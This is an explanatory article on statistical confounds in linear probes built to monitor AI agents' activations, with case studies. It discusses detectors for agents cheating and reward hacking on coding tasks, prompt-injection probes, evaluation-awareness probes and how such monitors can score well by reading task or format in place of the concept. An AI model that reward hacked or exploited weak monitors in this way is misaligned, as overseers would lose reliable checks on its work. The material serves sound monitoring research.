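# Separating episode-level confounds from concept signals in the activations of AI agents

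## Activations from agent runs as repeated measurements

A large language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space associated with a concept such as truth, anger or cheating. Projecting a new activation onto one of these directions gives a score that can be used to monitor for the concept.

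More and more of the activations now come from agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and reads the result, sometimes for dozens of rounds. One run therefore yields many activations that share the same task, instructions and earlier steps. If the agent cheats often on some tasks and seldom on others, a direction that seems to represent cheating may partly represent the tasks. Economists encountered the same problem much earlier in data on farms and workers.

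### Directions and probes

Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a vector that belongs to one token. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each component of each layer reads from it and adds its own output. Attention heads also read the vectors of all earlier tokens. An agent's instructions and task come at the beginning of the text, so the vector of every later token can take up information about them.

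The reason to look for a direction is the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it as the claim that a property corresponds at least roughly to one direction, so that an activation's projection onto that direction rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property. The paper treats this as a hypothesis to test layer by layer, and a given concept may not have a single direction.

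One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with a threshold. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues collected activations while a model processed true and false statements, then trained a linear probe to predict which were true. The probe separated the statements well in the early to middle layers. In later layers, the information about truth was either gone or no longer linearly separable.

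Difference in means is simpler still. The researcher subtracts the average of the activations that lack the concept from the average of those that have it. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) defines a concept direction this way at a chosen layer and scales it to a standard length.

These two recipes generally give different directions. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain why by writing an activation as the sum of an intended concept, an unwanted concept along a direction v, and noise. If the unwanted concept varies independently of the other two terms, the difference in means recovers v up to scale, whatever the shape of the noise. The best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which tilts it away from directions in which activations vary for other reasons. The two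 directions coincide only when activations vary equally in all directions. Following work in neuroimaging, Fel and colleagues call the difference in means a pattern, because it shows where the concept lies, and the probe a filter, because it is the direction along which a detector reads the concept best.

The independence condition holds on a balanced set of contrasting examples, where the researcher controls what else varies. It is the condition most likely to fail on agent runs, because they are seldom balanced.

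### How the data nest

*TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a proposal for a database of agent runs, describes this data in layers. The smallest unit it describes is the message, which may come from the user, the model or a tool. A step is one request to the model and the execution that follows. A turn consists of the steps that answer one user input, and a session consists of turns. Each request includes the accumulated context, so step 20 contains most of what step 19 contained. When an agent starts subagents, the session branches like a tree.

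Four levels are enough for the statistics: tokens within steps, steps within episodes, and episodes within tasks. An episode is one complete run on one task, and a task may have many episodes. A step is whatever unit gets one activation and one label. Some researchers use a whole turn as the step, while others use a single tool call or sentence.

A step has many tokens, so researchers have to choose which vector represents it. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) takes the residual stream at the last token of the run so far and trains a probe at each time step to tell success from failure. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) scores messages for emotion at the last token and for personality traits on the average over all tokens. Averaging reduces the influence of a step's exact wording. The last token's activation is computed from the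 entire step, but it also reflects how the step happens to end.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained a logistic probe to identify which step caused a run to fail. They passed the transcript of each failed run through a frozen model and took the activation at the last token of every step. This model was not the agent that had produced the run, but any model can process a transcript. They labeled the step that caused the failure 1 and all others 0, and pooled the steps of all training transcripts into one dataset. The transcripts average 9 steps in one part of their benchmark and 29 in the other, but the training objective does not use information about which transcript a step came from.

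### A model of one activation

Write i for the episode and t for the step within it. The activation is then

h_it = a_i + c_it v + g_t + u_it

The term a_i is the shift shared by all steps of episode i. It reflects the subject of the task, the system prompt, and the usual format of the tool output. The label c_it is 1 if the concept is present at step t of that episode and 0 if not, and the concept direction v is the change in the activation when the concept is present. The term g_t is the effect of the step's position, which matters because later steps have longer histories. The term u_it covers everything else. All terms except the label are vectors.

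*Evidence Subspace Projection* (2026) uses a similar additive model in work on detecting faked speech. It treats a representation as the sum of a common part, a shift for the dataset and an effect of the label, then compares labels within one dataset so that the shift cancels. The model here has a shift for each episode instead of each dataset.

The equation is a large simplification because it assumes that v is the same in every episode and at every step, and that position has the same effect in all runs. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues give reasons to doubt these assumptions in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*. They argue that the context grows and the environment changes after each action, so no two steps share a comparable baseline. They also cite evidence that the linear structure a probe relies on can change dramatically over a conversation. Still, each possible problem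 corresponds to a term in the equation, and we can relax the assumptions one term at a time.

Let p_i be the share of positive steps in episode i. An episode-level confound is a correlation across episodes between the shift a_i and p_i. Shifts that are unrelated to how often the concept occurs add noise, which averages out over many episodes. If p_i is the same in every episode, the shifts cannot correlate with it.

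The damage is easy to compute. Suppose that all episodes are equally long, and leave out position and noise. The difference in means over pooled steps is then

v + Cov(a_i, p_i) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the overall share of positive steps. The second term is pure contamination, and more episodes of the same kind will not shrink it.

Take a hundred runs on a coding task and a hundred on booking flights, each ten steps long. The agent cheats in eight steps of every coding run and in two steps of every booking run. Suppose one coordinate of the activation equals 1 whenever the text is about code and 0 otherwise, and has no connection with cheating. Its average is 0.8 over the cheating steps and 0.2 over the honest ones. The difference in means therefore puts 0.6 on that coordinate, where v has zero. (By the formula, the covariance is 0.15, and 0.15 divided by 0.25 is 0.6.)

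### The same farms, observed again

Economists call data panel data when they observe the same units, such as people, firms or farms, in more than one period. The textbook chapter *Causal Panel Designs* uses schooling and earnings as its example. A person's log earnings in a given year equal the return to schooling times that person's schooling, plus a term for the person's fixed traits, such as ability, plus an error that changes from year to year. The fixed term corresponds to a_i. A regression that pools all the person-years gives the right return only if the fixed term is uncorrelated with schooling in every period. *Causal Panel Designs* does not consider this credible, since background affects both how long people study and what they earn. The pooled regression also leaves the fixed term in the error, so one person's errors are correlated across years and ordinary standard errors are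 too small.

*Longitudinal Data Analysis with R* (Jarnach, 2026) simulates a problem that the economist Yair Mundlak identified in 1961. Five farms differ in soil quality, which the analyst cannot see, and farms with better soil hire more workers. Each extra worker adds 2.5 tonnes of output, but a comparison across farms in a single year gives 7.4 tonnes per worker. Comparing each farm with itself from one year to the next gives between 2.33 and 3.00 tonnes per added worker, much closer to the true effect because each farm's soil stays the same. In agent activations, the episode corresponds to the farm, the episode's shift to the soil quality, the label to the number of workers, and one coordinate of the activation to the output.

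The analogy is limited because an economist typically has one outcome per observation, while an activation has thousands of coordinates, which makes the confound easier for a probe to exploit. For example, the web-agent case study by Aghzal and colleagues has 300 episodes, and its model, Qwen2.5-7B, has activations with 3,584 coordinates. When there are fewer episodes than coordinates, then for any set of values, barring coincidence, some direction exists along which the shifts a_i take those values. They can even match each episode's p_i exactly, so a flexible enough probe can memorize the episodes.

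The second difference, which helps researchers who study agents, is that an agent can attempt the same task as often as the budget allows, whereas a farm cannot repeat its 1961 season. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. With repeated episodes of one task, a researcher can separate the task's contribution to a_i from that of the single run, or can look for runs of the task in which the concept occurred and runs in which it did not.

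### Within and between variation

Any quantity recorded at every step varies in two ways: steps differ from the mean of their own episode, and episode means differ from the overall mean. The total variance is the sum of the two parts. For a label of 0s and 1s in episodes of equal length it reads

p(1 − p) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

In the coding and booking example, the label's total variance is 0.25. The variance within each episode is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the shares of 0.8 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.09 around their mean of 0.5. So 36 percent of the label's variance lies between episodes, and only the remaining 64 percent is unaffected by anything that stays constant through a run.

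The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-episode variance divided by the sum of the between-episode and within-episode variances. It is 0 when all episodes have the same underlying mean and 1 when values never change within an episode. In the example, the coordinate for code has an ICC of 1. The label's ICC is 0.29, lower than the raw 36 percent, because episode means computed from ten steps would vary somewhat even if every episode had the same underlying rate. The standard correction for this variation lowers the between-episode variance from 0.09 to about 0.07 and raises the within-episode variance to about 0.18.

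Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation for whole runs, grouping them by question and recording whether each run was correct. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the share of variance in outcomes due to differences between questions ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o with search on the hardest level, to 0.774, for GPT-5 with search on the easiest. These figures are for success rather than activations, but labels related to success, such as giving up or faking a result, can be expected to cluster by task as well.

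The value of an ICC depends on the level at which one computes it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares configurations of agents on several tasks and points out that pooling the raw scores would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations, which would raise the pooled ICC above the ICC for any individual task. It removes the task means before pooling and reports an ICC of 39.4 percent. An ICC for episodes drawn from many tasks likewise includes any variance between the tasks.

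The labels of Zheng and colleagues are near the other extreme, with hardly any of their variance between episodes. Every transcript has exactly one failing step, so p_i is one divided by the number of steps and differs between episodes only because their lengths do. A confound could enter only through activation features that vary with run length.

### Scoring by pairs

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a score separates positives from negatives. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

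A pooled AUROC mostly compares steps from different episodes. If the coordinate for code in the example is used to detect cheating, it ranks 64 percent of pairs correctly, because the cheating step comes from a coding run and the honest step from a booking run. In 32 percent of pairs, both steps come from the same kind of task and tie, and in the remaining 4 percent the detector is wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though it only distinguishes coding from booking. Within-unit AUROC compares only steps from the same unit, here the same episode. These pairs all tie, so the within-unit AUROC is 0.5.

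The same distinction arises in medical statistics when patients are grouped by hospital. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) predicted deaths after brain injury for 2,081 patients in 35 centres. They argue that pairs of patients within a centre are the relevant ones when doctors use the model to choose among its patients. Likewise, a monitor that has to find the bad step in an agent's run needs a high within-episode AUROC, while one that has to pick out suspicious runs for review may legitimately use differences between runs.

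The average over units depends on how they are weighted. In the hospital data, the overall figure was 0.80, while the average over centres was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 with weights proportional to the precision of each centre's estimate. A unit with only positives or only negatives has no positive-negative pairs to compare, so it is left out of the average. In agent data, this can exclude many episodes.

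A pooled AUROC can overstate or understate how well a detector works within each source. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) had language models read transcripts from six sources and flag reward hacking, which means satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. They warn that a pooled AUROC can be high because a detector separates the easy positives of one source from the easy negatives of another. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, the pooled AUROC was 0.962 and the average over sources was 0.943. For GPT-5 Nano, the pooled AUROC was 0.817, lower than the average of 0.857. Scores that run higher in some sources than in others for reasons unrelated to the label would lower the pooled AUROC relative to the average, because they distort comparisons between sources but not within them.

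## Checking whether a pooled direction reads the run instead of the concept

In the coding and booking example, a detector that responds only to the kind of task reaches an AUROC of 0.80. A probe trained on the same runs could also be detecting the kind of task, and its score would not show this. Four checks can help reveal it. The researcher tries to predict the label from basic facts about each step, then from the words of the prompt, then with a probe for the suspected confound, and finally tests the original probe on tasks or conditions that were absent from its training data. The first two checks take very little work because they need no activations, and their results suggest which confounds to look for in the other two.

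### Predicting the label from metadata

Metadata here means anything known about a step without looking at its activation, such as the task, the tool, the step number, or the prompt length. A researcher can check for a confound by fitting a simple classifier to predict the concept from the metadata of the training runs, then computing its AUROC on the same test steps used for the probe. If the task is the suspected confound, a lookup table is enough. It scores each step by the rate at which the concept occurred in that task's training runs.

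*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors of whether an agent's run will fail. In its smallest example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, failing once on one task and nine times on the other. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs and exactly 0.5 within either task. In the paper's full collections of repeated attempts, this method reached up to 0.945, while published predictors that process the run itself often score between 0.85 and 0.94. More than 99.93 percent of the positive-negative pairs in these collections compare different tasks or different models, so the pooled AUROC measures almost nothing about how well a predictor distinguishes failing from successful runs of the same task. In a direct test of that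 ability, monitors that used only the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

Runs can share names as well as a task. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 synthetic agent runs for research on prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Each run has a "world", which fixes the names of the user, the user's company and the user's contacts. They wrote a lookup that gives each test run the most common category among training runs with the same world. It classified 86.1 percent of test runs correctly as attacked or not attacked, compared with 55.8 percent for always guessing the more common class. In banking, web, coding and medical runs it was right 93 to 98 percent of the time, because most worlds in those domains occur in only one category of run. In email, where all 47 worlds occur in every category,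 it was right only 47.7 percent of the time. The study didn't examine activations, but a model that processes these runs will have the names in its context, and a probe could use them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing the names with placeholders or keeping the test worlds out of the training data.

A metadata AUROC near 0.5 rules out confounding only by the metadata given to the classifier. If the metadata AUROC is close to the probe's, the test data cannot show whether the probe responds to the concept. Subtracting one AUROC from the other does not help much, because even a perfect probe can add only 0.04 when metadata alone give 0.96. Comparing steps with the same metadata, such as calls to the same tool, works better.

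The metadata classifier should also get only facts that a monitor could have. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained probes to detect prompt injections in recorded web tasks. Each task had a clean and an attacked version, and the metadata included the difference in prompt length between them. That difference is zero at every clean step and positive wherever the attack adds text, so the metadata classifier scored 1.000 on the two kinds of text injection, where the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score comes from a flaw in the test data and does not show what the probes had learned, since they never had the clean version for comparison.

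Some probes pass this check. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how much deleting the exchange in which an agent wrote its plan changes the agent's activations. The change shrinks quickly as the run goes on, so a probe that predicts its size might only be tracking the step number. On held-out tasks, a baseline with only the step number and its square explained 57.5 percent of the variance, while the probe explained 84.7 percent. The probe also explained 56.6 percent of the variance that the baseline left over. Mehta and Datta chose the layer using all tasks, including the held-out ones, which probably inflates the probe's score somewhat, but its lead over the baseline is large.

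### Predicting the label from the prompt's words

Many differences between tasks are missing from metadata tables. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in the prompt and ignores their order, can detect many of them. In agent runs, the task prompt is the same at every step of an episode, so the classifier can only predict differences between episodes.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran this check on probes for harmful requests. The probes were right more than 98 percent of the time on test prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases, was right 84 to 100 percent of the time, usually more than 95 percent.

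This does not yet prove that the probes respond to wording. Harmful requests contain words about harm, so a classifier could score well by learning either the wording or the concept. Telling the two explanations apart requires prompts where the wording and the concept don't match. Wang and colleagues made such prompts by having a language model replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a request for how to make a bomb became a request for how to make bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the harmless versions.

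A bag-of-words classifier can also account for much of a probe's score on agents. One prototype probe, meant to detect an agent working out how to misbehave at a deliberately low rate (for instance, by drawing a random number and comparing it with a threshold), had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out runs. A bag-of-words classifier given only the prompts scored 0.90, largely because of words such as "hex" and "ascii" in the instructions for drawing the number. On the email tasks, the probe scored only 0.83, below the bag-of-words classifier's overall score.

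*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports the opposite result for probes of the capabilities that a user's query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B beat a bag of words by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the property. A researcher can sometimes rule out the problem in advance. In one of the training sets covered by *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the model's response either repeats or contradicts information in the system prompt. Only the responses differ between honest and deceptive examples, so the system prompt alone does not predict the label.

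A weak bag of words is no guarantee, because it ignores layout, word order and everything the agent has read since the prompt.

### Training a probe for the confound

The first two checks show whether a confound could produce the score. The third tests whether the activations encode the confound in a form that ranks the concept. The researcher trains a second probe on the same activations, using the suspected confound as the label, such as the tool, the kind of task or the format, and then measures how well its scores detect the concept on the test steps. If its AUROC is close to the original probe's, the original direction may be little more than the direction of the confound. An AUROC near 0.5 makes this confound an unlikely explanation. The angle between the two directions gives further evidence, as does the original probe's AUROC after removing the part of its score that the second probe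 can predict.

One weakness of this check is that a probe for a confound can also learn the concept. If the agent cheats mainly when it uses one tool, a probe for that tool will also learn something about cheating and score well on it for the wrong reason. Training the probe only on steps without cheating avoids this.

A more direct approach is to create inputs that have the confound without the concept, and run the original probe on them. Li and colleagues did this for injections that appear as a banner on a web page. Their probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, separated steps with a malicious banner from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998. The metadata classifier reached only 0.614, so metadata did not explain the result. They then rendered other banners at the same step of the same run, on the same screenshot, in the same position, font and color. The probe separated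 banners of scrambled text from clean steps equally well, at 0.998, but reached only 0.691 for a plain colored rectangle. Its AUROC for separating malicious banners from scrambled ones was 0.489. So the probe had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it. It may still be somewhat sensitive to the content, because with only twenty test runs, the 95 percent interval around 0.489 is 0.327 to 0.647.

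Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used the same approach on probes meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real chat messages in benchmark formats, such as multiple-choice questions, and the usual probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect.

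### Holding out tasks and conditions

If test steps come from the same tasks as training steps, a probe can do well by recognizing the task and recalling how often the concept occurs there. Leaving whole tasks out of the training data prevents this. (Putting steps of a single run on both sides of the split is worse still.)

The post *Emotion steering moves cheat* reports an extreme example. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, took a coding test that it could pass only by cheating, under 17 conditions that varied the available way to cheat and the emotion vectors added to the activations. Probes that predicted cheating from the last token of the prompt had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, but only 0.49 to 0.52 at every layer from 4 to 24 when one condition was held out at a time. The author concludes that the probes had identified the condition and, with it, the condition's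 rate of cheating.

The design supports the same conclusion. At the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet written anything. If all runs in a condition start from the same prompt with the same added vector, as seems to be the case, their activations there are identical, and no probe can separate the runs that will cheat from those that won't. A score of 0.80 to 0.90 can then come only from differences between conditions, even though the post calls these figures "within-cell". The source is also weak because it has a single author, its labels come from a language model that agreed only moderately with a second model, and it appeared on the forum LessWrong under an automated rejection notice.

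A probe may do worse on held-out tasks because it learned the training tasks instead of the concept, because the model represents the concept differently from one task to another, or because the training tasks were too few or too similar. Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on one collection of harmful prompts caught between 0 and 43 percent of those in two other collections. Any of these causes could explain that result alone, but the harmless rewrites suggested that the probes had relied on wording.

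Success on held-out tasks is not conclusive either. A confound can be common to all tasks, such as a tool that the agent always uses when the concept occurs, and a probe that reads it will work just as well on new tasks. A probe may also be able to predict a new task's base rate. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model that uses only properties of the task to predict whether an agent will solve an unseen programming task, with an AUROC of 0.841. A held-out test therefore needs to compare steps within each task as well as across tasks.

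### File overwrites in GLM-5.3-Flash

The most complete application of these checks to an agent is *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, by Sarfati at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Sarfati tested whether the model's activations show that it is about to change an existing file. The agent worked on real bug reports from open-source projects, with up to 40 tool calls per episode. In some episodes it was told to fix the bug, and in others only to diagnose it without changing any existing files. After every call, the software compared the project's files with a copy from the start of the episode. The call counted as an overwrite if an original file had changed or disappeared, so the labels required no human or model judgment.

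In the first collection, the agent had two tools, a bash command line and a dedicated editing tool. The 300 episodes contained 7,433 calls and 579 overwrites. On 273 held-out calls, the probe had an AUROC of 0.9807. But 561 of the 579 overwrites went through the editing tool, and nearly all harmless calls went through bash. A scorer that used only which tool the agent was about to call had an AUROC of 0.9590 on the same calls. Holding out whole projects, which Sarfati also did, could not reveal this confound, because the agent preferred the editing tool for overwrites in every project.

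Comparing only bash calls removes the difference in tools, but just 18 of those calls were overwrites. The probe ranked these above 530 harmless bash calls with an AUROC of 0.9679. The direction that separates the two tools reached 0.9189 on the same comparison, even though every call used bash. This is probably because almost every call to the editing tool was an overwrite, as described above, so that direction also captured overwriting. When Sarfati removed the tool direction's contribution, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.8753.

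For the second collection, Sarfati removed the editing tool, so the agent had to make every change through bash. The collection has 300 new episodes, with 7,914 calls and 546 overwrites. Python scripts made up 91 percent of the overwrites, but only 13 percent of all Python scripts overwrote anything, so the kind of command was now a weak predictor. Sarfati still matched on it, pairing each of 544 overwrites with a harmless call that used the same mechanism (a Python script for a Python script, for example) at a similar step and with a similar prompt length. Both calls in a pair came from the same kind of episode. The agent never broke the rule against changing files in the diagnosis episodes, so if those episodes had supplied the harmless calls, the instructions alone would have predicted the label.

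Sarfati trained the new probe on eight projects and tested it on four others. It uses the activation at the token that opens a tool call, before the model has written the tool's name or any of the command. The results on the 350 matched test calls, with the first collection for comparison, were:

| Scorer | First collection | Matched second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite probe | 0.9807 | 0.9859 |
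| Identity of the coming tool | 0.9590 | same for all calls |
| Probe for the type of command | not reported | 0.6545 |
| Step, prompt length and presence of reasoning | not reported | 0.5763 |

The command-type direction was almost perpendicular to the overwrite direction, and removing its contribution lowered the overwrite probe's AUROC only to 0.9761. The model's written reasoning did not explain the score either. On the 156 test calls preceded by reasoning, a word-count classifier on that reasoning had an AUROC of 0.8925, while the probe had 0.9942. On the 194 calls without reasoning, the probe's AUROC was still 0.9783.

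The two calls in a matched pair never come from the same episode, which is an important gap in the matching. In the notation of the model for one activation, the difference between them contains the overwrite direction v plus a_i − a_j, the difference between the two episodes' shifts. Matching reduces the parts of that difference that depend on the mechanism, the step and the prompt length, but not those that depend on the bug report or how the episode has gone so far. The two calls can also come from different projects. This is less of a concern because the test projects were new to the probe, so it cannot have memorized their shifts, and because its AUROC within each of the four projects was between 0.97 and 1. Still, episodes in which the agent edits a lot could differ from others in some way that is common to all projects. A within-episode AUROC would test this, and 192 of the 200 episodes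 that asked for a fix contain at least one overwrite.

Matching also cannot show exactly which concept the probe has found. The probe flagged 24 of 40 calls in which the agent edited a file it had created, although these do not count as overwrites. Most of its few false alarms in the matched test were attempted edits that failed. The direction seems to represent an intention to edit an existing file, which is close to the label but not identical.

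### What a confounded direction may still contain

A probe can rely on a confound and also respond to the concept, so a good score from metadata does not show that the probe's direction is useless.

The formula for the pooled difference in means, v + k, shows why the objection is correct. Here k is the contamination from the episodes' shifts. If this direction is used to score new steps on which the confound no longer correlates with the label, the average score of the positives minus that of the negatives is (v + k)·v, or |v|² + k·v. Unless k points strongly against v, this gap is positive, so the direction still ranks the steps better than chance and the contamination only adds noise to the scores.

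Sarfati's first probe, applied without retraining to the matched calls of the second collection, had an AUROC of 0.9401. Leaving out the 67 calls that came from bug reports in its training data made no real difference (0.9444). The probe had therefore learned about overwriting, though its score on the first collection was poor evidence of that. Testing the suspect direction unchanged on calls where the confound is constant provided better evidence.

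The direction's contamination still matters for other uses. Anyone who adds the direction to a model's activations to change its behavior adds k along with v. A monitor with a fixed threshold will raise false alarms when the confound appears alone, as with the chat messages in benchmark format. When Devbunova trained a new probe on tests and chat messages in both formats, the share of reformatted chat messages classified as tests fell from 94.5 to 7.2 percent. The activations therefore contained a more useful signal than format, although it may not represent being tested. All the chat messages came from one source and all the tests from others, so the new probe could have learned to distinguish the sources.

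The banner probe may partly detect malicious instructions too. Malicious banners scored higher than banners with a harmless instruction in ordinary English, with an AUROC of 0.718 and an interval of 0.585 to 0.867, which excludes chance. But Li and colleagues had only five harmless instructions, and a probe trained on text injections alone scored 0.512 on malicious banners, which gives no sign that text injections and banners share a representation of malicious instructions.

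Sometimes we cannot tell from the data whether a probe detects the concept or a confound. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. The questions for each type came from a different benchmark, and the probe was right 100 percent of the time. They then used a regression to remove from the activations everything predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for chance, and they concluded that format accounted for the entire separation.

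The fall to chance was almost inevitable. Each type of reasoning has its own benchmark, so removing the average difference between benchmarks also removes the average difference between types. Once all classes have the same mean activation, the best logistic probe on the training data gives every example the same prediction, even if the model represents the three types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may remove genuine signal and suggest removing only the number of options and the length, but that would leave in the differences in vocabulary and subject matter between benchmarks. Separating reasoning from source requires a benchmark that contains more than one type of reasoning.

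## Choosing the unit whose mean is removed

Subtracting a unit's mean removes everything that is constant within that unit, whether the confound or the concept, as the test by Sahoo and colleagues illustrates. In a good unit, therefore, the confound stays constant while the concept varies. In agent data, the unit can be a type of task, a single task, an episode, or a set of runs that continue from the same starting point.

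### What each unit removes

The episode's shift a_i has three parts:

a_i = b_k + d_j + r_i

The term b_k belongs to the task type, such as coding. The term d_j distinguishes one task from others of its type, for example by the subject of a bug report. The term r_i distinguishes one run from other runs of the same task, for example by an early error message that stays in the agent's context until the end.

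Subtracting the mean of each task type removes only b_k. This discards almost no data, because a type with hundreds of episodes nearly always has steps with the concept and steps without it. But if the agent cheats mostly on the harder coding tasks, the resulting direction may still partly represent difficulty.

Subtracting the mean of each task also removes d_j, which can greatly change a result. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared a probe on activations with a baseline that used only three features describing a run's length. After one to ten turns, the baseline beat the best probe at predicting failure by 0.029 to 0.093 in pooled AUROC. Within tasks, the baseline scored only 0.502 to 0.503, so its pooled score came mostly from differences between tasks.

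*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also compares runs within tasks, using only tasks with both failed and successful runs. Its strictest measure compares an agent's stated confidence only at the same step of the same task. This also removes the effect of position, g_t, but leaves fewer pairs.

Subtracting each episode's mean removes all three terms. If an episode has only one task, b_k and d_j are the same at every step, so they are part of the episode's mean. The researcher does not need to know which task it was.

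Subtracting the task mean does not remove differences between episodes of the same task. Suppose an agent attempts one coding task in two episodes of ten steps each. In the first, an error message raises one coordinate of the activation by 1 at every step, and the agent cheats in eight steps. In the second, there is no message, and the agent cheats in two steps. Subtracting the task mean of 0.5 leaves 0.5 at every step of the first episode and −0.5 at every step of the second. The coordinate then averages 0.3 over the cheating steps and −0.3 over the honest ones, so the difference in means is 0.6 even though the coordinate has nothing to do with cheating. Subtracting each episode's own mean instead leaves zero at every step.

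An episode can also contain several tasks, for instance when a user asks the agent to fix a bug and then to book a flight. The task term then changes partway through the episode, so subtracting the episode mean does not remove it.

The drawback of using episodes is that both labels have to occur in the same run. If each step independently has a 5 percent chance of containing a concept, about 40 percent of ten-step episodes and 92 percent of fifty-step episodes will contain it at least once. Real labels tend to cluster, which lowers these shares.

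Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used the episode as their unit. Their agent, Qwen3.5-27B, worked on coding tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. In each run, they subtracted the average activation of the other sentences from that of the sentences labeled as hacking, then averaged these differences over runs with equal weights. Five of the 24 training runs contributed nothing because none of their sentences had the label, even though all 24 runs ended in a hack. The dataset has one run per task, so the task mean and the episode mean are the same. The subtraction does not remove anything that changes during a run. For example, hacking sentences tend to come shortly before the agent's next action.

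If the label belongs to the whole run, subtracting the episode mean leaves no difference between labels to measure. The researcher can instead stop a run at some step, called the branchpoint, sample many continuations from there, and use that group of continuations as the unit. They all share the same task, instructions and history, so subtracting their mean removes b_k, d_j and the part of r_i that arose before the branchpoint. Whatever arises afterward remains, including differences in the length of each continuation and the output of its tools. This method requires a model that the researcher can run repeatedly and branchpoints from which both outcomes occur.

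### Gemma 3 27B from a shared prefix

*Where models change their minds* (Abdibayev, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind at Labelbox, a company that supplies data for training AI models. Labelbox appears to have published only this blog post about the experiment, so the results rest on the company's own account. Abdibayev wanted to find the layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B that best separates cheating from honest work. The choice of layer matters for natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic had introduced to translate activations into readable text, because each one works at a single layer and is expensive to train.

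The tasks came from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 331 command-line environments where an agent can cheat, with 3,632 recorded exploits. Abdibayev replayed the beginning of a run and sampled many continuations from that point, called the branchpoint. One task at one branchpoint formed a block. (The post uses "episode" for a single turn and "trajectory" for a complete run.) A language model judged each continuation to be legitimate, a shortcut, or failed or unclear. At every layer, Abdibayev averaged the activations over the response and subtracted the block's mean, both when fitting a linear probe and when scoring it on other blocks.

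The starting point was only approximately the same for all continuations. The software could not resume a saved terminal session, so it reran the earlier commands in a fresh environment and added information about the branchpoint to the prompt.

Tests on held-out tasks did not support layer 61, which an early dataset of 421 continuations from eight tasks had suggested. Most of the eight tasks led mainly to one outcome, and probes trained on shuffled labels matched the best pooled scores.

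Abdibayev then expanded the collection to 87 blocks with 50 continuations each. Excluding failed and unclear continuations, about 70 percent of the blocks still had only one outcome. Many of those blocks must have had a nearly certain outcome, because even an outcome with a 5 percent chance would appear at least once in 92 percent of blocks with 50 decided continuations. Changing the sampling temperature did not reliably help.

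A stronger judge made more difference. With its labels, 29 of the 87 blocks each had at least ten shortcuts and ten legitimate solutions, so the first judge's labels had caused some of the imbalance. Some tasks were also flawed. In 16 of the 54 environments that Abdibayev audited, an agent could get full reward without doing anything meaningful. After filtering and new runs with cleaner prompts, 11 blocks remained, each with at least 20 continuations of each kind, for a total of 682 continuations.

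On this cleaned set, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.56 to 0.60. These scores were higher than with shuffled labels but below the 0.65 that Abdibayev wanted from a useful detector. No layer stood out, and layer 61 lost its apparent advantage once the comparison stayed within blocks. One block with a sound grader showed a clear separation, but a text-only classifier scored within 0.0003 of the probe there.

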